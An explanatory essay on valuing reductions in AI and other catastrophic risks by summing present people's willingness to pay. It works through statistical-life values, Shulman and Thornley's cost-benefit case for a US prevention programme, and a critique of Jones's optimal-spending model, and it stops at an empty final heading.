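# Pricing AI extinction risk by adding up the value of present people's lives

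## What is being added up when extinction risk is priced by present lives?

Governments routinely put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death to compare the benefits of a safety rule with its cost. Since the early 2000s, a few economists, lawyers and philosophers have applied the same method to risks that could kill everyone, and more recently to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. They add up what people across the population will pay to reduce their own risk of death. The total is an estimate of what a society would pay to make extinction less likely. It counts only people who are alive now, whereas longtermist arguments rest on the enormous number of future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

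The simplest calculation multiplies the value placed on a life by the risk of death, then adds up the result across the population. US agencies value reducing risk at roughly $10 million per expected life saved. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) multiplies this by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). For a population of 330 million, the total is $33 trillion, compared with annual output of some $28 trillion. People can be willing to pay more than a year's income because they would be protecting all their remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. Jones suggests that if the danger falls somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. These figures value removing the whole risk, but what a government should spend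 also depends on how much spending lowers it. With that included, Jones's model still typically justifies spending more than 1% of GDP a year.

Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, and Jason Matheny both used the value of life to argue for a high willingness to pay to reduce existential risks, Posner in 2004 and Matheny in 2007. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that the US government should spend much more on prevention even for the sake of living Americans alone. They cite Posner as a precedent but object that Matheny measures cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then applies a threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

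### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million figure is a value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose that each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million. Removing the risk would prevent one death among them on average, though nobody knows whose, so economists say that the group values one statistical life at $10 million. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a US Environmental Protection Agency FAQ page, gives an example with the same total, in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. The VSL depends only on the average payment, so a group in which half would pay $200 and half $1,800 has the same VSL as one in which everybody would pay $1,000.

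Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, defines the VSL as the rate at which people trade money against the risk of death. If a person will pay m dollars to cut that risk by Δp, then

VSL = m / Δp, and so m = VSL × Δp.

The second equation is the step from $10 million to $100,000. Adding up the payments of N people gives N × Δp × VSL. Since N × Δp is the expected number of lives saved, summing the payments gives the same total as multiplying expected lives saved by the VSL. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves 3.3 million American lives in expectation, and 3.3 million times $10 million is again $33 trillion.

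This arithmetic assumes a constant rate of exchange between money and risk, however large the risk. EPA describes the risk reductions from its rules as small, up to 1 in 1,000 per year. A 1% risk is ten times that upper figure, though people would face it over a decade or more.

EPA states that its VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. People who spend $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death imply a VSL of $10 million, but few of them could find $10 million to escape certain death. The agency has proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction", because the old one makes people think of a mugger demanding your money or your life. It would then report the value per micro-risk, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The theory and data would stay the same, so a VSL of $10 million would be reported as $10 per micro-risk.

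### How economists measure it

Most of the evidence that US agencies use comes from wages. If one of two otherwise identical jobs carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more, the people who hold it are trading money for risk at $10 million per statistical life. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists estimate the danger premium using hedonic wage studies, which statistically control for factors like education and industry. Shulman and Thornley give servicing nuclear reactors and flying new planes as examples of dangerous jobs. Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags reveal the same trade-off. Researchers can also ask people what they would pay for a stated reduction in risk, often around 1 in 10,000. European agencies tend to prefer this method.

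EPA (2024), in its guidelines for economic analysis, lists the 26 estimates behind its own figure, which range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. EPA fits a statistical distribution to them and takes the mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. All five survey estimates lie below that mean, so the wage studies pull it up. The underlying studies appeared between 1974 and 1991, and EPA warns that the wage data may contain considerable measurement error and that people's attitudes to risk may have changed since. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023), in *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, reviewed the later American literature and judged it rich enough to support revising EPA's figure.

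*Value of Statistical Life*, which pools seven earlier meta-analyses, gives a central VSL of $8.0 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $2.4 million to $14.0 million. At those limits, avoiding a 1% risk is worth between $24,000 and $140,000 per person. Uncertainty about the VSL can therefore change the answer by a factor of about six, but even $24,000 is more than a quarter of a year's output per person.

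The standard VSL also comes from a different kind of risk, the everyday hazards of jobs that workers choose and have some control over. EPA's guidelines list eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, and ordinary or catastrophic. EPA warns that applying a VSL from one category of risk to another may introduce bias, but researchers disagree on the direction and size of these effects. EPA's scientific advisers found the evidence good enough to adjust for the timing of a risk and for growth in income over time, and left all other adjustments to sensitivity analysis. Anyone who applies the standard VSL to extinction from AI therefore has no accepted way to correct for the difference between the two kinds of risk.

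### Official figures in 2026

The round $10 million is now on the low side. The Department of Transportation (DOT), which lists its current value alongside its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million for changes in risk that occur in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. EPA's default remains $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, which analysts must update to the year of their analysis. At DOT's value, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $142,000 per person.

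Inflation accounts for part of the rise since 2012, and higher incomes account for the rest. HHS assumes the VSL grows in proportion to real earnings, which puts its central estimate at $15.6 million by 2035, not counting inflation.

Agencies apply one value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone, whatever their age or income. The Consumer Product Safety Commission departed from this in 2024 with guidance that set the VSL of minors at twice that of adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing thin evidence and inconsistency with other agencies, and returned to a single value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). The convention matters for extinction, which would kill people of all ages, because a uniform VSL counts each death the same. An analyst who instead used the value per year of life that HHS also publishes ($611,000 at a 3% discount rate) would give more weight to the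 young.

Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) records that in January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that EPA did this because it believed the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than they deserved, and that it presented the change as lasting while it considers other techniques. DOT and HHS both issued higher values two months later, so federal agencies are not generally moving away from the VSL.

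### Willingness to pay, utility and the compensation test

These sums add up people's willingness to pay (WTP), the most that each person would give up to have a risk removed or reduced. Economists also use willingness to accept (WTA), the least that a person would take as compensation for bearing a risk. Buying a helmet is evidence of WTP, while extra pay for dangerous work looks more like WTA. In standard theory, the two are nearly equal for a risk of 1 in 10,000, so economists can use both kinds of evidence to estimate a single VSL. For large risks they can differ greatly, because people's means limit their WTP but not their WTA, and someone may refuse any sum to take on a large enough chance of death.

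Behind both stands utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person by that person's own preferences. The marginal utility of money is the amount that one more dollar adds to it, and it is lower for the rich than for the poor. Write V for the utility that a person would lose by dying and u′ for the marginal utility of money. A small payment of m dollars costs the person about m × u′ in utility, and a cut of Δp in the risk of death brings a gain of Δp × V. The most the person will pay is the m that makes these equal, which gives

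m / Δp = V / u′.

The left-hand side is the VSL. Jones makes the same conversion in his model, where he divides the utility of future life by the marginal utility of consumption. American consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so a VSL of $10 million makes an average remaining life worth around 180 years of consumption.

A person may therefore offer a large payment either because they have a lot to lose or because a dollar means little to them. Suppose two people would lose equally by dying, but one is rich enough that an extra dollar adds half as much to their utility as it does to the other's. The richer person will pay twice as much for the same cut in risk, and adding up willingness to pay will count the benefit to them as twice as large. The total can therefore differ from the utilitarian sum of the economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem derives social welfare as a weighted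 sum of individuals' expected utilities. Agencies reduce the effect of income when they use the same average value of a statistical life for rich and poor, but that average still depends on how rich the country is.

A policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test when total WTP exceeds total cost, because those who gain could then compensate those who lose and still be better off. Say a pollution rule costs the owners of a factory $8 million, and 10,000 neighbours would each pay $1,000 for the cleaner air, or $10 million in total. The neighbours could pay the owners $8 million and still be $2 million better off, so the rule passes, even if they never pay the owners anything. EPA explains benefit-cost analysis to the public in these terms, though without using the name Kaldor–Hicks, and it concedes that the test ignores how gains and losses fall on different people.

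### Why the payments are added together

A smoke alarm protects one household, so, as with most purchases, the buyer only needs to compare the price with their own WTP. A lower risk of extinction is a public good: everyone benefits at once, one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's, and nobody can exclude those who did not contribute. The cost arises once, however many people benefit, so it should be compared with the sum of everyone's WTP. Paul Samuelson gave this rule its standard form in 1954: a society should provide more of a public good until the sum of everyone's WTP for a little more equals the cost of providing it.

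Suppose a safety programme costs $330 billion and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At a VSL of $10 million, each American would pay up to $10,000 for it. No individual would fund the whole programme for a $10,000 benefit, and each has a reason to let the others pay. But the amounts Americans would be willing to pay add up to $3.3 trillion, ten times the cost. An equal tax of $1,000 a head would cover the programme and give each person a benefit worth ten times the tax.

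The result depends on whose payments are counted. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of a global catastrophe (at least 5 billion deaths) by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, which include a lower VSL and heavy discounting of the future benefit, the measure is too expensive for the United States alone. It would be worth funding for a group of nations that split the bill, because more people's payments would count towards the same total cost.

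The usual VSL also leaves out what people would pay for the safety of others, such as their children or neighbours. EPA notes that in many studies people offer more when a measure protects others as well as themselves. A worker who takes extra pay for a dangerous job, or a cyclist who buys a helmet, is weighing money against only their own risk, so a total built from such choices measures only what people would pay for their own survival.

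## How do Shulman and Thornley reach their figure?

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year programme the US government could fund against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and be worth at least $646 billion to Americans. When they released the paper in 2024, Shulman was an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The paper is now a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection on the view that improving the long-term future is among our most important moral tasks, though their argument does not depend on that view.

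### From Ord's estimates to a 1% risk of death

Shulman and Thornley start from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. He put the risk from AI at 10%, the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 3%, and the risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, because humanity could recover even from a very destructive nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley also count global catastrophes from which humanity could recover, so for nuclear war they use Ord's 5% estimate of the chance of a full-scale war.

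If the three risks are independent, the chance of getting through the century without any of these catastrophes is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83,

which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk x is the same in every decade, then (1 − x)^10 = 0.83, and x is about 1.85%. A global catastrophe on their definition kills at least 5 billion people out of a world population that should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each person's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. Multiplying 1.85% by 5/9 gives 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the average risk down to roughly 1%. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

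Some of these steps are imprecise. Ord's 10% for AI includes existential catastrophes that Shulman and Thornley wouldn't count as global catastrophes, such as AI systems taking control and leaving most people alive but permanently powerless. Shulman and Thornley also assume that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people. Yet Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than the one predicted by the study they cite for that death toll, and both put the chance of such a war at about 3%, not 5%. The pandemic figure, by contrast, is too low, since Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that would kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

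The assumption that risk is spread evenly over the century matters most for AI. On that assumption, Ord's 10% is about 1.05% a decade. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whom Shulman and Thornley cite, estimated in 2021 that the risk before 2070 was above 10%, or about 2% a decade if spread evenly. Shulman and Thornley say their own view of when advanced AI will arrive is closer to Carlsmith's than to Ord's. They acknowledge that the most dangerous years may be more than a decade away, which would make this decade's risk lower than average.

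According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord told readers that his figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude, not to be precise. Almost four years after the book came out, he judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that nuclear risk had gone up. On AI, he described changes in both directions. Language models are not inherently agents, and they learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so the threat he had focused on in the book no longer applied directly. But he thought people would be able to build powerful agents out of them, and the world's largest companies had begun to race each other.

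Errors in the 1% figure do not change the calculated benefits, which depend on how many percentage points the programme takes off the risk. The starting level only helps to judge whether that cut is believable. A cut of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, but it would be more than half of a risk ten times lower.

### What the programme would buy

Most of the money would go on pandemics. Shulman and Thornley take the Biden administration's 2023 request for pandemic preparedness and biodefence ($88.2 billion over five years) and double it to cover ten years. This money would pay for measures such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, would add $122.4 billion, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention another $0.8 billion.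 They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk, with measures such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

They then assume that the whole programme cuts the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. This lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across a population of 330 million. They use a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, so the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion.

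Because agencies discount future benefits, the final figure is lower. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. They discount it at 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

These assumptions halve the benefit. If the lives were saved five years in, on average, the same inputs would give about $906 billion.

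Some of the benefit would go to Americans who are not yet born. Thornley uses population projections and life expectancies to calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025. Their share is worth about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think all these inputs are too cautious. They consider a 0.5-point cut in risk a better estimate, and they prefer the department's main VSL for 2021 and a 3% discount rate. The table compares the two versions.

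| | Conservative inputs | Preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| VSL | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Value before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| Annual discount rate over ten years | 7% | 3% |
| Value after discounting | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar, at a cost of $400 billion | $1.60 | $20 |

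The larger cut in risk accounts for most of the difference. With the preferred VSL and discount rate but a cut of only 0.1 points, the programme would return about $4 per dollar.

Shulman and Thornley also check the result against a standard from health care, where American analysts often cite $50,000 as the most a medical treatment should cost per year of healthy life. They argue that this figure is out of date and that inflation and growth since the 1990s would take it above $100,000. At $100,000 a year, the conservative version of the programme is worth about $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, the programme would be worth less than it costs, although they believe many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

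### Is a cut of 0.1 points plausible?

Shulman and Thornley say that they do not have room for a full defence of the 0.1 points. Instead, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 but differ in everything we are uncertain about, in proportion to the evidence. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one in every 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture, but it only restates the claim and adds no evidence for it.

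The programme could reduce the risk by somewhat less than Shulman and Thornley assume and still be worth its $400 billion cost. At the conservative inputs, it needs to cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or roughly a thirtieth of the assumed risk over the decade. If it achieved only half the reduction they assume, its benefits would fall short of its cost at these inputs, but would exceed it with their preferred VSL and discount rate.

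Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points is much harder to accept. A reduction that large would remove more than a quarter of the assumed risk, and about 94% of the itemised cost is for pandemics. Ord's 3% per century for engineered pandemics is equivalent to 0.30 points per decade. Even if the programme eliminated that risk entirely, the $20 billion for nuclear war and AI would have to provide the other 0.2 points. The programme could also reduce the risk of pandemics that kill billions without being existential catastrophes, but Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much risk these add. The ratio of 20 is therefore weaker evidence for the programme than the ratio of 1.6.

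### Splitting the programme into its parts

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts fail. Suppose the whole programme cuts the risk by 0.1 points, and the pandemic measures account for 0.04 of that. With the conservative inputs, their share is worth about $258 billion, which is less than the $300 billion they cost. A government that applied the test to each part would drop the pandemic measures and keep the rest.

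The table shows how much each part must reduce risk to cover its own cost under the conservative inputs, and compares that reduction with the risk per decade implied by Ord's figures.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years | Break-even cut in risk | Assumed risk per decade | Share of that risk to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $299.6 billion | 0.046 points | 0.30% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.51% | 0.3% |
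| AI | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 1.05% | 0.15% |

The AI figure comes from dividing its cost by the value of a 0.1-point cut:

($10 billion / $646 billion) × 0.1 points ≈ 0.0015 points.

AI safety work would therefore need about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe this decade, which amounts to saving about 2,800 American lives in expectation. If only Americans already alive count, the reduction in risk needed to break even rises to 0.0019 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone instead of five people in nine, it falls below 0.0009 percentage points. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate for AI is ten times too high would need to believe that $10 billion of work could remove 1.5% of that smaller risk.

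This makes AI one of the strongest parts of the programme, but the calculation only shows how effective the work would have to be. Safety research might not reduce the risk, and could raise it by helping companies release powerful systems sooner. The $10 billion also leaves out the losses from going slowly. Shulman and Thornley say that avoiding an AI disaster probably requires cautious deployment as well as research, and caution could delay new medicines and other benefits of AI.

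The pandemic measures have the highest threshold to meet, but they would also prevent smaller disasters. One estimate puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual risk of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures would cost. Pandemics on that scale have happened about once a century, which is an annual risk of 1%, so the measures would need to prevent roughly one in five. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable. If they are right, the pandemic measures are worth their cost even without an estimate of the risk of unprecedented catastrophes, whereas the case for AI spending has no such support from past events.

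When a draft of the chapter appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, Ord argued that cost-benefit analysis should measure what each additional dollar achieves. If the programme as a whole only just passes a cost-benefit test, he argued, its weaker parts probably fail, and the government should fund something smaller. He added that analysts usually disapprove of basing a large spending decision on such a speculative estimate.

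Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis would need to address this. But he pointed out that the calculation combines several cautious assumptions, and he thought each measure would plausibly pass with more reasonable ones. He wrote a new paragraph with less conservative benefit-cost ratios. He also argued that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair reply to anyone who would treat an uncertain benefit as zero, but it doesn't show that the 0.1-point estimate is unbiased. People who already favour a programme may well overestimate its effect.

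Ord also objected that the result depends on the size and wealth of the country. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure. The same programme would then bring Britain about one twenty-fifth of the benefit. To justify Britain paying the full $10 billion alone, even the AI work would need to cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points. Thornley replied that smaller countries could join a coalition and share the cost. Ord noted that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and Thornley accepted the point.

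### Why they count only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out because they want an argument that a democratic government could act on. The best-known longtermist argument is based on the claims that the future could contain an enormous number of people, that their lives will be good on average, and that a future with more good lives is better. Many people reject the conclusion that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley also object that the argument "overshoots", because if the loss is that large, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth making for a tiny cut in extinction risk.

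Under such a policy, Shulman and Thornley suggest, a government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a very small risk, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut programmes like Social Security and medical care. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. Cost-benefit analysis has a natural limit because it is based on what citizens would themselves pay, so it rarely justifies asking them for much more than is in their own interests.

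They also think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending would achieve much less. One measure can also make another less useful. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading widely this decade, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. If safer research halves the chance of an outbreak, it removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. But if an observatory has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, safer research removes only 0.25 points. The example shows why returns diminish but not how quickly, so the claim that longtermists would lose little remains a judgement.

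Ord disagreed that longtermism overshoots. In his comments on the draft, he said that a person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still accept limits on the sacrifices a government may force on people, just as believing that foreigners matter equally does not commit anyone to giving them everything. Many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without making it outweigh everything else. In his own book, he proposes raising spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, with 1% as a possible longer-term goal. He also objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable" and preferred "infeasible", because voters elect representatives partly to exercise moral leadership, as some did in ending slavery.

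Thornley replied that the criticism applies only to the best-known argument, and he agreed that others do not overshoot. He was concerned that a government can't use those others to work out how far an intervention must reduce the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. He kept the word "unacceptable" because he thinks there is also something wrong with imposing large costs well beyond what citizens are willing to pay. He did not object to longtermists using moral arguments to win support for measures that pass the test.

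Ord is right that caring about future people does not require unlimited sacrifice, but Thornley points out that counting only the living has a practical advantage. With the conservative inputs, Shulman and Thornley's method prices each thousandth of a percentage point of risk at about $6.5 billion, and officials can compare any proposal with that price. Ord's target of 1% of world output sounds sensible, but he gives no reason to choose 1% over 0.1% or 3%.

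Shulman and Thornley do count future generations indirectly, through what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments, including any concern for people not yet born. They want governments to consider it when deciding whether to fund projects such as refuges, which would save few people alive today but could help survivors rebuild. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each to refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

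## How much does Jones's model say to spend on reducing the risk?

Shulman and Thornley test one programme with a fixed cost. Jones asks how much a society should spend if it can choose any amount, so he also has to assume how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. His baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to reduce a 1% risk of extinction. But his calculation appears to count the cost of only one of those ten years. If all ten are counted, the same assumptions imply spending nothing on a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP a year on a 5% risk.

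### Dividing income between consumption and safety

The model has a representative agent, a single imagined person who stands for the whole population. The agent divides an income y between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. At the end of the first period, which lasts ten years in the baseline, everyone dies with probability δ(x), and this probability falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the danger has passed for good and the agent enjoys the rest of their life, which has utility V. With u(c) for the utility of consumption and β for the discount on the future, the agent maximises

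u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Another dollar of mitigation means a dollar less to consume, which costs the agent u′(c) in utility. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), for an expected gain of −δ′(x) × βV. The agent should keep spending until the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

To turn this into a share of income, Jones uses the elasticity of risk to spending, η, which is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. By definition η = −δ′(x) × x/δ(x), so −δ′(x) can be replaced by ηδ(x)/x. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

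s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c),

where s is the share of income that goes to mitigation. Spending should therefore be higher when it is more effective, when the risk is larger, and when people value the rest of their lives more. The last term measures that value in years of consumption, which is about 180 at a VSL of $10 million.

For a rough answer, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

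0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

An elasticity of 0.01 means that 1% more spending removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious guess but gives no evidence for it. In a draft from January 2025, he wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

### Solving the baseline

For a fuller answer, Jones specifies how the risk responds to spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1% with no mitigation, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. If x is the share of GDP spent each year for ten years, then

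δ(x) = 0.5% + 0.5% × exp(−6.93x).

The 6.93 comes from the assumption about effectiveness. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, and exp(−0.693) is one half.

The curvature of utility, γ, is 2, so the marginal utility of consumption is 1/c². If income is 1, the agent consumes 1 − x, and each further dollar of mitigation hurts more than the last. Jones also reduces the value of life from 180 to 135, because an average American aged 40 has about 40 years left now but only 30 when the danger arrives. Discounting at 1% a year for ten years brings it down to about 122. Putting these numbers into the condition for the best level of spending gives

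1/(1 − x)² = 6.93 × 0.005 × exp(−6.93x) × 122,

which rearranges to

exp(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)².

We can solve this equation by trial and error. At x = 10%, the left side is 2.0 and the right side is 3.4, so the agent should spend more. At x = 20%, the left side is 4.0 and the right side is 2.7, so 20% is too much. The two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when x is 15.8%. Spending that much removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

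The baseline is almost nine times the rough answer of 1.8%, mainly because it assumes that spending is much more effective. Its elasticity at the optimum is 0.275, compared with 0.01 in the rough calculation.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
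| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |

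More effective mitigation can raise or lower the best level of spending. The agent spends less when spending barely reduces the risk, because most of the money would be wasted. When spending is very effective, the agent can remove most of the removable risk for little money and then stop. In a further variant that also values one future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5%.

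### When the best answer is to spend nothing

The agent should spend nothing if even the first dollar brings less benefit than it costs. Jones works out roughly when this happens. In the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.5% of 120 years of consumption, or about 60% of one year's GDP (consumption and GDP are the same in the model). He multiplies this willingness to pay by the number of years and by the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. If the product is below 1, the best level of spending is zero. In the baseline it is

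0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

If money were a fifth as effective, or if only a fifth as much of the risk were removable, the product would fall to 0.6 and the agent would spend nothing. The agent would also spend nothing if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew each uncertain input at random from a range, with every value in the range equally likely. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%. The share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from 0% to 100%, and spending one year's GDP removed between 0% and 99% of that share. The VSL ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives ranged from 5 to 20 years.

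| Simulations | Mean spending, % of GDP a year | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only living people count, risk up to 2% | 8.1 | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4 | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Only living people count, risk up to 10% | 20.7 | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The 8.1% mean and the 15.8% baseline are easy to confuse because Jones's conclusion describes the baseline assumptions and then gives the best level of spending as "more than 8%". The baseline uses the middle value of each input. The mean is lower partly because the best level of spending is zero in a third of the runs. It averages about 12% in the others.

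The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, so it isn't the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is right. A government that doesn't know the inputs has to pick one level of spending for all cases, so it should choose the level with the best average outcome. That level can differ from the mean, which is the average of the levels that would be best in each case.

The detailed results come from the March 2025 working paper. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the version published as a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by the volume's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, gives his baseline as around 16%. Jones repeated the simulation results in slides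 from August 2025. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, reports a mean of slightly more than 8% and no spending in about a third of runs.

### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

Under the baseline assumptions, spending a year's GDP on reducing the risk would cost more than three times what it is worth. In the slides, Jones summarises these assumptions by saying that this spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With a VSL of $10 million, that cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 to each person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

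The recommended 15.8% has the same problem. Over ten years, it adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, but removing all the removable risk would be worth only about 60% of one year's GDP. This spending would remove two-thirds of that risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model's first period lasts ten years, and the formula for the risk gives the agent credit for ten years of spending. The agent also gives up consumption in each of those years. But the equation compares the loss of a single year's consumption with a life worth 122 years of consumption. If the period is a decade, the value of life should also be in decades, which makes it 12.2. The equation then becomes

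exp(6.93x) = 0.423 × (1 − x)².

With no spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.423. The first dollar therefore buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, and later dollars buy less, so the best level of spending is zero.

The same correction reduces the rough answer of 1.8% a year to about 0.18%. It does not affect Jones's simpler figure of 5–10% of income a year, because he already divides by the number of years in that calculation.

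With the correction, the best level of spending is zero in every row of the sensitivity table. The row closest to justifying spending assumes that spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk. There, the first dollar buys 98 cents' worth of safety. The variant that counts one future generation still justifies spending, but about 4.9% of GDP a year instead of 29.5%. By a rough calculation, only about one in six of the main simulation runs would justify any spending, compared with two in three in Jones's results.

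Larger risks still justify large sums. The next table keeps his other baseline assumptions and changes only the initial risk.

| Risk of extinction over the decade | Jones's equation, % of GDP a year | With all ten years of cost, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 39.5 | 15.8 |

Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. If the VSL is the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation now uses, the threshold drops below 2%. Jones's 15.8% follows from his assumptions when the risk is 10%, ten times his starting risk. These larger risks are even further from the small risks that economists used to estimate the VSL.

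### How large is the risk?

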